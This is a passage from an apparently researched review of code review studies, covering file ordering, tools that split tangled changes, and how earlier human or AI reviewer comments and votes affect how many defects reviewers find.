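The author of a change could also set the order and explain it in the description. Nineteen developers in the survey asked for this. Authors know why they edited each file, and some already guide reviewers in person. In Baum and colleagues' survey, 19 percent of respondents said they often or always review together with the author. However, an order set by the author follows the author's understanding of the change. The developer who switched the library's fee from cents to dollars had forgotten that the loan desk's limit was in cents, and so would have been unlikely to tell the reviewer to compare the fee with the limit.

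### Opinions about the alphabet

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 53.9 percent of the developers who rated alphabetical order called it suboptimal, 10.2 percent called it optimal, and the rest were neutral. Developers who used it liked it no more than those who didn't.

Two of the survey's headline numbers need care. Most of the 63.9 percent of developers said to worry about missing bugs had only answered "maybe". According to the paper's abstract, 57.6 percent report that alphabetical order increases context switching, but in the results that figure is the share who navigate other than alphabetically. When the researchers sorted 1,076 written explanations by theme, 133 (12 percent) were about context switching and losing the thread. The most common theme, with 293 explanations, was a point in favor of alphabetical order, its predictability.

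The researchers estimate that about 19 percent of respondents expected to give better feedback if they saw the files in their preferred order, while 59 percent thought only that they might.

None of these answers measures how many defects reviewers find. In the position experiment, most participants said that a defect's place in the list made no difference to them, and in the test of the ordering theory, people complained about orders that did not reliably reduce the number of defects they found. Developers are better at judging how tiring or annoying an order is. Several survey respondents described writing a comment and then reaching a later file that made it pointless. An order that prevented this would be worth having even if reviewers found no more defects.

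### Some file is always last

Any order that moves one file up moves another down. If reviewers give less attention to the end of the list, sorting by risk can direct their attention to the files that need it most, without increasing the total. The gain depends on how well the tool predicts where the defects are, because a wrong prediction can put a defective file near the end, where it gets less attention.

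The position experiment illustrates the trade-off. Participants who saw the corner case first and the missing `break` last found 52 percent of the defects in total, and those who saw them in the reverse order found 44 percent. This difference is well within what chance would produce, although the order had a large effect on whether participants found the corner case.

Grouping related files could do better than this because it would make files easier to compare, instead of just moving attention around. But no experiment has yet shown that reviewers find more defects when a tool groups related files or puts the largest changes or likely trouble spots first. Olewicki and colleagues counted comments, Bagirov and colleagues rearranged old data, and the direct test of grouping was inconclusive. Rahman and colleagues concluded from their repository study that alphabetical order isn't a neutral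 default, but they didn't try another order. There is some evidence for reviewing tests first. In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues (2019), which Bouraffa and colleagues describe, developers who did this found a larger share of the defects in the tests and the same share of those in the program itself.

A team can also shorten the list of files. Baum and colleagues left importance out of their theory because they would rather remove clearly unimportant parts from the review and order the rest to be easy to understand. Removing forty files with one-line renames might make the last file the sixth instead of the forty-sixth.

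## Changes that mix several tasks

A reviewer can easily set one-line renames aside when each is in a separate file, but developers often mix them with other work, sometimes on the same line. Researchers call a change that combines edits for unrelated purposes a tangled or composite change. In *Untangling Changes*, Herzig and Zeller describe a developer who, while fixing a bug in one module, notices and fixes a typo in another and an outdated call in a third, then saves all three edits together.

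Suppose the library realizes that its loan desk hardly ever refuses anyone over unpaid fees, because the desk compares a fee in dollars with a limit in cents. The developer who corrects the limit is also adding an option to receive notices by text message. The program already has variables called `text`, so the developer renames them `wording` to avoid confusion and submits everything together. The letters mark the separate blocks of new lines:

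```
src/main/Borrower.java
A  +   boolean wantsText;

src/main/CardPrinter.java
       void print(Borrower b) {
   -       String text = b.name;
   -       printer.print(text);
B  +       String wording = b.name;
B  +       printer.print(wording);
       }

src/main/LoanDesk.java
       boolean mayBorrow(Borrower b) {
   -       return b.hasAccount() && calculator.fee(b.daysLate) < 1000;
C  +       return b.hasAccount() && calculator.fee(b.daysLate) < 10;
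       }

src/main/NoticeMailer.java
       void send(Borrower b) {
   -       String text = "You owe $" + calculator.fee(b.daysLate);
D  +       String wording = "You owe $" + calculator.fee(b.daysLate);
           log.record(b);
   -       mail.send(b, text);
E  +       if (b.wantsText) phone.send(b, wording);
E  +       else mail.send(b, wording);
       }
```

The reviewer has to work out which task each line serves, because the task determines what counts as correct. The renaming shouldn't alter what the program does, while the fix and the option should. Block E serves both the renaming and the option, so the reviewer has to apply both standards to it at once.

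A renaming mistake is easy to miss among other edits. Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, found a case in Ant, a tool for building software. The change was meant to handle read-only files, but it also renamed a method's parameter from `force` to `forceOverwrite`. The line that stores the value still used `force`, so the method ignored the value passed to it. The same developer corrected the mistake soon afterwards and noted that no test seemed to catch it.

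### How often changes are tangled

*The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (Herzig and Zeller, 2013) gives the best-known figure, that up to 15 percent of bug fixes in five Java projects were tangled. This figure is uncertain because Herzig and Zeller couldn't classify 2,498 of their 3,047 bug-fixing commits, according to *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020). Of the 549 they could classify, 298 (54 percent) were tangled, though commits that are easy to classify may not be typical. Herbold and colleagues therefore treat 15 percent as a minimum. A later extension of Herzig and Zeller's study, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, gives a range of 7 to 20 percent.

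Tao and Kim read 453 changes of every kind, each at least two lines long, from four Java projects and judged that 78 (17 percent) addressed more than one issue. The share ranged from 8 percent in Ant to 29 percent in JFreeChart.

Herbold and colleagues had four people independently label each of 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 bug-fixing commits, and counted a label if at least three of them agreed. Only 25.1 percent of the lines helped to fix the bug, but most of the rest were tests (39.6 percent) and documentation (14 percent), which usually belong with a fix. In the program's own code, 49.2 percent of the lines were part of the fix. The median share per commit was higher, at 75 percent, because some commits with many unrelated lines lower the overall share.

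| Study | Unit | What counts as tangled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzig and Zeller | Bug-fixing commits | More than one concern | Up to 15% |
| Tao and Kim | Changes of any kind | More than one issue | 17% |
| Herbold and colleagues | Bugs | A fix mixed with restructuring or unrelated improvements | 12–35% |
| Herbold and colleagues | Changed lines, all files | Any line outside the fix itself | 66–75% |

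The last two ranges reflect disagreement among the people labeling. In the program's own code, they failed to agree on 14.3 percent of lines, mostly over whether a line was part of the fix or a separate improvement. If trained readers with unlimited time can't settle this, reviewers will sometimes fail to as well. The share of changes matters more to reviewers than the share of lines, and between one change in eight and one in three seems a fair estimate for these projects. The projects accepted all of these changes, so the rate among submitted changes could be higher wherever reviewers ask authors to separate their work.

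### Splitting a change by definitions and uses

A tool could separate the tasks in a mixed change. Barnett, Bird and colleagues developed one of the simplest, ClusterChanges, at Microsoft in 2015 and describe it in *Helping developers help themselves*. Freire (2016) describes the algorithm formally and reimplements it for Java in *Automatic Decomposition of Code Review Changesets in Open Source Software Projects*.

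The algorithm treats each unbroken run of added or modified lines as a region, and cuts any region that crosses from one method into another. It ignores deleted lines, so a fix that only removes code belongs to no group. It then looks through the new versions of the changed files for every definition (of a method, field or variable, for instance) and every use of one. It links two regions if any of these is true:

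- Both are in the same method.
- One contains a definition that the other uses.
- Both use something whose definition is in one of the changed files but not on a changed line.

Finally, it puts each region in its own group, then merges any two groups that a link joins. Two regions can therefore end up in the same group without a direct link, if a chain of links connects them.

In the library's change, the algorithm finds three links:

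| Regions | Reason for the link |
|---|---|
| A and E | A defines `wantsText` and E uses it |
| D and E | Both are in the method `send` |
| C and D | Both use `daysLate`, which `Borrower.java` defines on an unchanged line |

The result is one group with A, C, D and E, and another with only B. The algorithm has split too little, because the bug fix in C has nothing to do with text messages. The link between C and D is an accident. If the developer had stored the new option in some other file, `Borrower.java` wouldn't be part of the change, the algorithm wouldn't see the definition of `daysLate`, and the fix would be in a group of its own. (Both regions also use `fee`, but that creates no link because the fee calculator's file hasn't changed.)

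It has also wrongly separated B and D. They are parts of the same renaming, but each method has its own variable called `text`, so nothing connects them. No grouping of these regions could be fully right, because E contains both the renaming and the option. To separate those, someone would have to write an intermediate version of the line.

Freire saw the second kind of error. In 15 pull requests that the algorithm had broken into more than ten small pieces, it often missed renamings that followed a pattern, as well as methods that only an outside framework calls. Freire found no case of the first kind among 50 other pull requests, but only two of those clearly contained independent tasks, so the algorithm had few chances to merge tasks by mistake.

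### What the evaluation of ClusterChanges measured

Barnett and colleagues ran the tool on 1,000 changes submitted for review at Microsoft. They called a group trivial if it was confined to one method or one region. According to Freire, about 42 percent of the changes had at least two non-trivial groups, compared with 22 percent of 1,000 pull requests from popular Java projects.

Neither percentage measures how often changes are tangled. Two groups with no link between them may still serve one purpose, as the library's renaming shows. A two-task change may also have only one non-trivial group, if one of its tasks fits inside a single method. Freire overlooks the second case in concluding that at most 22 percent of the pull requests were composite, even though one of the two mixed pull requests in the sample of 50 had been split that way.

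Barnett and colleagues also interviewed 20 developers, each within three days of submitting a change with two to five non-trivial groups. Sixteen said these groups were correct and complete. Two thought everything belonged together, and two wanted to combine some of the trivial groups. Eighteen said they would like to use the tool on their next change. These answers are encouraging, but they come from people who already understood the code because they wrote it. The study didn't test whether reviewers would find more defects with the tool.

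### Other ways to split a change

Tao and Kim's method also follows dependencies, and it includes deleted lines. It also groups edits that only affect formatting, and it groups edits that resemble each other. The similarity rule is meant for cases like the library's renaming. But adding another kind of link can only merge groups. If ClusterChanges linked B to D because they are similar, the library's whole change would become a single group.

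Tao and Kim tested their method on the 78 composite changes they had found. Three people split each change by hand and agreed on an answer, and the method matched that answer exactly in 54 cases (69 percent). This is a strict test on real changes, but all of them were known to need splitting, so it doesn't measure how often the method would break up a change with a single purpose.

Later researchers represented a change as a graph of dependencies and trained neural networks to decide which parts belong together. More recent methods use a language model to identify the purpose of each edit. *Atomizer* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one edit corrects a variable's type and another corrects the name of a function whose result is assigned to that variable. Methods based on dependencies group the two edits because they share the variable. Atomizer has a language model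 describe each edit's purpose, groups edits with similar purposes, and then has the model check each group for edits that don't fit.

Zhu and colleagues compared several methods on C# code by the share of changed statements that each put in the right group:

| Method | Approach | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ClusterChanges | Definitions and uses | 10.9% |
| Herzig and Zeller's method | Several hand-made rules | 28.3% |
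| Flexeme | Clustering of a dependency graph | 33.0% |
| UTango | Neural network on a graph | 45.4% |
| HD-GNN | Neural network on a layered graph | 50.5% |
| Atomizer | Language model | 57.0% |

Even the best method put more than four statements in ten in the wrong group. Zhu and colleagues also report 96.7 percent for Atomizer, but that figure includes unchanged statements, which make up most of the code. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) reports that another method based on language models did 44 percent better than the best earlier method on C# and 82 percent better on Java, but these relative gains can't be compared directly with Atomizer's 57 percent.

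The score for ClusterChanges is hard to reconcile with the 16 of 20 developers who accepted its groups. Part of the reason is probably how the test changes were made. Researchers merged two or three real commits into each change, then scored methods on how well they recovered the original commits, not on how well they matched splits made by hand. ClusterChanges tends to leave many small pieces, which a developer may tolerate but which lower its score. An original commit may also mix several tasks, in which case a method loses points for splitting it correctly.

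In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) object that the original commits aren't the only reasonable way to divide a change, and that the score ignores whether the program still runs after each step. In their example, one edit replaces the only entry in a list of storage systems and another changes the default to match. Applying either edit without the other breaks the program. They tested four existing methods on 131 patches written by a coding agent. Depending on the method, between 20.6 and 37.4 percent of the resulting sequences had at least one step where the project's tests wouldn't load.

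Their own method, RucTangle, tries each step and reorders or merges the pieces when one fails. All of its sequences ran, with a median of eight steps. To test whether these sequences are useful, the researchers gave them to other AI models that were repairing bugs in agent-written patches. One model's success rate rose from 26.9 to 31.3 percent and another's from 30.8 to 36.0 percent, but two of the six models didn't improve. The models also received the result of an automatic search for the step that caused the bug, so the gain may not come from the splitting alone. The experiment is also weak evidence about whether splitting helps human reviewers.

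### Testing split changes on reviewers

Tao and Kim had eighteen students answer questions about twelve composite changes, showing them half file by file and half as a tool had divided them by task. The students scored higher on the divided changes, averaging 9.40 compared with 7.94 (p = 0.01), and took about as long. But the division itself nearly answered some of the questions. One asked which edits in a change didn't follow the general pattern, and the tool had already grouped edits by pattern. The researchers also used only changes that the tool had split correctly. The result shows that a good split helps people describe a change, but not that it helps them find what is wrong with it.

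*The effects of change decomposition on code review* reports a more direct experiment with 28 participants: 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. They first added three small features to a Java version of Pac-Man, about 3,000 lines long, to get to know the program. They then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files on GitHub. The changes gave one enemy a new movement strategy and moved a method shared by all the enemies into their parent class. The researchers had seeded three defects.

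Fourteen people reviewed everything as one pull request, and 14 others reviewed the two tasks as separate pull requests. Assignment was random, with the groups balanced for experience. Participants worked wherever they liked, and software recorded their screens.

| | One tangled change | Two separate changes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
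| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13.9 min | 12.7 min | 0.66 |
| Median time from first defect to second | 3.7 min | 6.3 min | 0.17 |

Splitting changes didn't measurably help people find defects, but the samples are too small to rule out a benefit. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 26 percentage points fewer defects found with separate changes to 12 points more.

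The only statistically significant difference is in false alarms, comments that report a defect in sound code. For example, one participant wrote that a method was used in only one class, when other classes used it too. The published averages imply that six people in the tangled group raised one false alarm each, compared with one person in the other group. With so few cases, significance depends on the choice of test, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08. One researcher classified all the comments and had to decide whether each one that didn't identify a seeded defect was a false alarm or a suggestion. The group with fewer false alarms made more suggestions, so a few borderline decisions could have produced much of the difference.

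The screen recordings offer a possible explanation. People with separate changes more often opened related files and followed chains of calls before commenting. In the tangled group, half the false alarms came from people who had worked out what the code was for but judged it without looking at the code around it. Looking up where a method is used would have prevented the mistaken remark about the single class.

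The group that reviewed separate changes agreed more often that the edits were logically separated. But the two groups gave similar answers about how hard the change was to navigate and did equally well on questions about its purpose.

### Fewer false alarms but no more defects

If splitting changes does reduce false alarms, that is useful, because the author of a change has to read and answer every mistaken remark and may "correct" code that was fine. In the tangled group, 20 of 26 defect reports were right, compared with 17 of 18 in the other group. But these results give no evidence that splitting would help a team whose main problem is bugs that get past review.

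The two results could plausibly differ. A reviewer who misjudges which task a line serves may object to it even though it is correct for its real purpose, and separating the tasks removes that confusion. But a wrong limit in the loan desk is just as hard to notice in a change of its own, because the reviewer still has to know that the fee is in dollars. Splitting therefore removes some of the extraneous load but doesn't change the intrinsic load. At 100 lines, there may also have been little extraneous load to remove. A larger tangled change might show a benefit, but each part of a split change is also shorter, so an experiment would have to separate the effect of length from the effect of having one task at a time.

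### Defects between the parts

Splitting a change can also make a defect harder to find. The change that caused the library's trouble with the loan desk was tangled. It switched the fee from cents to dollars and also stopped people without an account from borrowing, so the same reviewer could see both the new unit and the loan desk's limit of 1000. If the developer had submitted the two tasks separately, the change to dollars would have shown only the fee calculator. The limit would have appeared in the other change, where nothing suggested that the fee had a new unit.

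ClusterChanges would have kept those halves together, because the loan desk's changed line uses the method whose definition changed. An approach that groups edits by purpose is meant to separate them. Zhu and colleagues consider a shared variable a misleading reason to group two edits, which is right if each group should contain one task. But one edit can also break another through a shared variable or method. The grouping that best explains why a developer made each edit may therefore be a poor one for finding delocalized defects.

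Reviewing the parts separately can also produce false alarms. In Jiang and colleagues' example, a reviewer who saw only the new default would rightly object that no such storage system exists, unless they knew that the other half of the change would follow.

Neither experiment on reviewers reports separate results for defects that span two tasks, so it is unknown how often splitting a change hides one. An author can reduce the risk by submitting the tasks as separate commits within one pull request. The reviewer can then read each task alone and look over the combined diff afterwards, though this means reading some lines twice.

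## Comments already made by people and by AI reviewers

When the library's reviewer opened the first change, a colleague had already commented on the wording of the overdue notice, on the same line that printed cents with a dollar sign. The comment might have helped by drawing the reviewer's attention to that line, or done harm by suggesting that the wording was its only problem. The first comments now often come from an AI reviewer, which may have gone through every file before a person opens the change.

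### One comment from a colleague

Spadini and colleagues tested how a single human comment affected 85 developers, 73 percent of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each participant reviewed one of two short Java changes. Each change had three seeded defects, two of one kind and one of another. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw a comment that pointed out one of the two similar defects and seemed to come from an earlier reviewer, while the others saw no comments. They recorded who found the second similar defect and who found the different one.

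In the first change, the two similar defects were missing checks for null on a method's inputs. A Java variable that should hold an object can instead hold null, meaning no object, and a program that tries to use it will usually crash. Reviewers rarely look for missing checks on inputs because they expect whoever calls the method to have checked already. The third defect was a corner case, an unusual input for which the code returned the wrong value. The second change had two corner cases and one null defect, which didn't involve an input and was of a kind reviewers normally look for.

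| Comment was about | Defect left to find | Found with the comment | Found without it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null check | Second null check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 12.19 (2.19–67.94) |
| Null check | Corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.43 (0.09–2.00) |
| Corner case | Second corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 1.77 (0.54–5.81) |
| Corner case | Null defect | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.81 (0.25–2.64) |

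The comment about a null check made people about five times as likely to find the second null-check defect. Spadini and colleagues write that it made them 12 times more likely, but 12 is the odds ratio. The confidence interval is very wide because only two people found the defect without the comment, though even at the lower end of the interval the comment doubled the odds.

The comment about a corner case had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that comments act as reminders, which help when they mention something reviewers wouldn't have thought of and add little when reviewers are already looking for it. Participants' explanations fit this, since several who saw no comment and missed the null check said they don't normally check for null or had assumed the input would be valid. The statistical evidence is less decisive, because a test of whether the two comments differed in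 their effect gives a p-value of about 0.07.

Participants weren't good judges of whether a comment had helped them. Ten people saw the corner-case comment and found the second corner case, and five of them said the comment had influenced them extremely. But nearly a third of the people who saw no comment found the same defect.

### Whether the comment distracts

Spadini and colleagues had expected existing comments to draw attention away from other kinds of defect. They found no significant loss and concluded that existing comments aren't "negative primers". The experiment therefore doesn't support the warning that earlier comments keep reviewers from noticing anything else, but it doesn't show that comments are harmless either.

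In the first change, 82 percent of participants found the corner case without a comment, and 67 percent found it after reading a comment about the null check. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.09 to 2.00, so if 82 percent is the true rate without a comment, the rate with one could be anywhere from about 30 to 90 percent. Across both changes, 27 of 43 people (63 percent) found the remaining defect when they saw a comment about something else, compared with 30 of 42 (71 percent) without one. Combining the changes narrows the range somewhat, with a rough interval for the difference running from 28 percentage points worse with a comment to 11 better.

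The researchers argue that the effect would have been trivial even if they had recruited ten times as many people and seen the same proportions. That is reasonable for the second change but not for the first, where a helpful comment about one defect would have nearly doubled the number of people who missed another. An experiment would need about 120 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size, and this one had 21 and 17.

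Some participants' explanations do suggest distraction. In the second change, people who missed the null defect said they had concentrated too much on algorithmic mistakes, and people who missed the second corner case said they had focused on the first. But participants who saw no comment could have been distracted in the same way after finding a defect themselves.

Spadini and colleagues also checked whether their participants could be primed. They flashed words containing the letter T for 150 milliseconds each, then asked whether more English words contain T or some other letter. About 70 percent of participants leaned towards T, which the researchers took as a sign of availability bias. But everyone saw the T words, so there was no control group, and T is a common letter anyway.

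### Earlier votes

A colleague's verdict may influence reviewers differently from a comment on a particular line, because it covers the whole change. Thongtanunam and Hassan, in *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality*, looked for such an influence in 83,750 changes to OpenStack and Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces. Reviewers in both projects vote for or against changes and can see earlier votes.

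Reviewers were more likely to vote in favor when a larger share of the earlier votes were favorable, when there were fewer earlier comments, and when they had often reviewed the same author's work. These visible signals predicted votes better than characteristics of the change itself, such as the number of added lines. One OpenStack reviewer explained a +2 vote by noting that a colleague had already given the change +1.

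Most of this agreement could arise without any influence. If a change is good, two people who never see each other's votes will probably both approve it, and including the number of added lines in a model does very little to account for the change's quality. Familiar authors may also write better code. Experiments can separate such explanations, as *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* does for labels on the author, but nobody has randomly assigned earlier votes to real changes.

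Thongtanunam and Hassan also asked whether changes had more defects when a larger share of their reviewers had voted the same way as earlier reviewers. They found a significant association, but it was weaker than the associations with the characteristics of the change and the amount of review activity. They concluded that teams shouldn't worry too much about the effect on quality.

### Starting from a GPT-4 review

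An AI reviewer usually leaves more than one comment. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when developers start from a complete set of review comments. The 29 participants, all with professional experience, reviewed whole Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines rather than diffs. The researchers had seeded the programs with 48 issues, most of which made the code harder to maintain rather than causing wrong results.

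The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, participants had no AI review. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, the review listed every seeded issue. The researchers wrote this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told participants it was machine-made.

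| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded issues reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

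With the GPT-4 review, participants reported a median of 50 percent of the seeded issues, the same as without it. The review already contained 42 percent of those issues on average, so participants seem to have added very few. If they had searched as well as people without a review, and GPT-4 had found a random 42 percent of the issues, they should have reported about 71 percent.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review biased participants towards the places it mentioned. That may be right, but GPT-4 could also have listed mainly issues that participants would have found anyway. The total would then stay at 50 percent even if everyone searched just as hard. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, gave GPT-4 Turbo files from 179 pull requests on which people had made 447 useful suggestions, and the model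 made only 10 percent of those suggestions. This is some evidence against so much overlap, but the two studies used different code, and some overlap in the experiment is likely because both people and the model would notice obvious issues.

The experiment was also small. After adjusting for the program, the type of issue and the reviewer's experience, the estimated effect of the GPT-4 review on the odds of finding a seeded issue was almost exactly zero. But the 95 percent interval runs from halving the odds to doubling them, so a substantial benefit or loss is still possible.

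The number of different lines with comments fell from 484 to 371 because different reviewers commented on the same lines. Individual reviewers didn't comment on significantly fewer lines. This is the result people most often take as proof of anchoring, but some of the overlap is automatic. If two reviewers of the same program both keep a comment on line 40, it counts as one line. Reviewers may also have read lines they didn't comment on.

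A team would still lose something if its reviewers became more alike, because two people who notice different things find more between them than two who approve the same list. The extra issues in the GPT-4 condition were also less serious. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the seeded issues, 1.8 for the extra issues that people had found unaided, and 1.6 for GPT-4's extra issues. GPT-4 had missed some severe mistakes, such as a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

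Participants took somewhat longer with either kind of AI review, though the differences weren't significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements.

### What the complete review can still show

GPT-4 is far behind current models, so its 42 percent result is out of date. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook boundary errors, including a wrong loop ending and a mistake about leap years, every time it reviewed them. The complete-review condition is much less dated because it simulates an AI reviewer that catches every seeded issue and raises no false alarms, so it doesn't depend on what any model could do in 2024.

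Participants kept almost everything in the complete review, which was correct. They also reported an average of 5.6 further issues each, compared with 4.7 in the GPT-4 condition, so an excellent review didn't make them stop looking. But it didn't make them faster. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, while people without a review spent 12 minutes writing their own. A better model removes the time spent dismissing bad comments, but a careful reviewer must still check the good ones.

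This condition can't show how people would treat a review that is nearly perfect. Every supplied comment was right and the review covered all the seeded issues, so participants had no wrong comments to reject and no omissions that could lead them to miss an issue. Few participants can have had time to develop much trust in the reviewer. Someone who has worked for six months with an AI that is almost always right might check less and save time, but also accept its rare mistakes.

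Current models still miss some defects. *The Specification as Quality Gate* also tested AI reviewers on defects that can be recognized only by knowing the program's subject, and they found between none and all of them, depending on the defect and the model. In one case, the code used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, Claude warned about an assumption concerning sorted data and declared the method correct. A person who starts from that review has a plausible but different problem to think about and a false assurance that the method is correct.

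An experiment on this danger would compare how many reviewers find a serious defect when they have no AI review and when they have an excellent one that omits that defect. The need for such experiments is widely recognized, but there is little evidence so far. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of how well AI reviewers find bugs, still relied on the GPT-4 experiment for evidence of how AI reviews affect people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of AI-written pull requests, lists controlled studies of reviewers' automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, as future work.

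### AI reviewers at work

Field studies show how people use AI comments in their jobs, though none of them measures how many defects reviewers missed. Reviewers at work can accept far fewer AI comments than participants in the laboratory. In *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (2024), Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues gave 59 reviewers at Mozilla and the game company Ubisoft a tool that suggested comments written by GPT-4o. The reviewers accepted 8.1 percent of the suggestions at Mozilla and 7.2 percent at Ubisoft, while participants in the GPT-4 experiment kept about 80 percent.

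Part of the reason may be that the Mozilla and Ubisoft reviewers had to accept a comment to include it, while the participants in the experiment had to delete a comment to remove it. Reviewers at work also have to answer to the author for any comment they pass on. A team worried about uncritical acceptance could therefore start by requiring reviewers to opt in to each comment.

Atlassian's *how we cut pr cycle time with ai code reviews* says that an AI called Rovo Dev is now the first reviewer on every pull request. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports on a year of its use in more than 1,900 repositories. Pull requests took 30.8 percent less time to complete, and people wrote 35.6 percent fewer comments. The paper counts the fall in comments as a lighter workload, which is fair if the AI had already made the missing comments, but comments would also fall if people read less carefully. Other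 companies haven't all become faster. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* summarizes a study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer to close.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined the order of comments in 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. When an AI agent started the review, or several agents took part, the agent usually posted a summary and a person answered with one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the change was merged. In two of the three groups of projects, these reviews were significantly faster than reviews by people alone.

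That exchange looks like anchoring, but a simple change may need only a short reply, and routine maintenance was more common in agent-started reviews than in human-only ones. Zhong and colleagues also report that reviews with AI had more warning signs of poor quality, but the increase came mainly from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI that reviews everything will trigger that sign automatically, so the increase is weak evidence of whether the human reviewers missed more.

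A randomized trial at Meta offers firmer evidence on review time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* describes a system that reads each human reviewer's comment and proposes an edit to resolve it. The edits were meant for the person who wrote the change, but at first reviewers saw them too. This increased the time reviewers spent looking at a change by 6.7 percent according to the paper's results table, or 5.5 percent according to its text.

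Meta then collapsed the suggestions for reviewers and ran a second trial, in which the increase was 1.2 percent and not significant. A rough interval from the published figures runs from 4 percent less time to 7 percent more, so the original slowdown may have remained. The paper nevertheless treats the problem as solved. Neither trial measured whether reviewers overlooked anything while they read the suggestions.

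### Why a full review may act differently from one comment

A human comment about a null check helped people find another, while a whole review by GPT-4 seemed to add little to what they found. These results are compatible because a single comment can prompt reviewers to look for more of the same, and in the first experiment there was one more to find. A list of nine assorted comments doesn't direct the search in this way, and the reviewer has to read each one, find the code it refers to and decide whether it is right, which uses time and working memory that could have gone into searching.

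A full review also makes the code it doesn't mention look approved. If an AI has commented on eleven places across every file but not on the loan desk, it seems to have checked the loan desk and found nothing wrong, an impression that a colleague's single remark about the wording of a notice wouldn't give. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a developer worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

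Relying on silence isn't always a mistake. Suppose that one line in ten like the loan desk's limit is wrong, and that an AI reviewer finds 80 percent of such errors without raising false alarms. When it says nothing about a line, the chance that the line is wrong falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.022

A busy reviewer would be right to look elsewhere first. But if the AI has no way of knowing that the library's limit is ten dollars, it may find none of the errors that depend on this fact. Its silence is then no evidence against such an error, and the chance of one is still 10 percent. Reviewers become anchored when they treat the AI's silence the same way whether or not it could have found the error. To avoid that, they need to know which kinds of defect the AI tends to miss, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

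The two experiments differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show whether it matters who wrote the comments. Spadini and colleagues asked participants to look only for bugs, while most of the issues that Tufano and colleagues seeded concerned maintainability. Participants in the first experiment added remarks beside someone else's, while those in the second edited a draft that became their own review. A cleaner test would show people the same comments, either one or ten of them, and randomly attribute them to a colleague or an AI.

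### Hiding comments until after a first pass

If earlier comments narrow a reviewer's search, a tool could hide them until the reviewer has submitted some of their own. Reviewers for scientific journals similarly write their reports before seeing each other's. Tufano and colleagues recommend the same order for AI reviews, and Crupi and colleagues suggest using AI as a further check after the manual review.

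It helps to have people review code before they see the AI's comments, because people and AI reviewers find different things. Crupi and colleagues judged that about 40 percent of the comments made only by GPT-4 Turbo were worth considering, while the model missed nine-tenths of what people suggested. When two reviewers miss such different things, a team gains most by letting each search independently and then combining the results. An independent first pass also shows the team what its AI reviewer misses. If people always read the AI's comments first, they may overlook the same defects, and the team will have no record that the AI missed them.

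Spadini and colleagues considered hiding human comments too, but decided that their results didn't justify it. Reviewers would waste time reporting the same defects, learn less from one another, and lose the reminder that raised detection of the second null check from 12 to 62 percent. Reviewers who saw the comments after a first pass would benefit from the reminder only if they went through the code again, and many won't do that once they have submitted their own comments.

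There is better evidence that showing human comments helps reviewers than that it harms them. A colleague's approval, unlike a comment, doesn't tell the reviewer what to look for. Hiding votes until the reviewer has voted would therefore lose little information, and it would remove a possible source of pressure, though the observational evidence for that pressure is weak.

The case for hiding a full AI review is stronger, but doing so would also take more of the reviewer's time, because they would have to find and describe problems that the AI has already listed. Reviewers are already short of time. After maintainers adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, people submitted about 8 percent more pull requests and bots about 5 percent more, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*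 (2026) mentions a company where managers demanded twice the output and AI review largely replaced human review. Under such pressure, some reviewers would submit an empty first pass just to reveal the comments.

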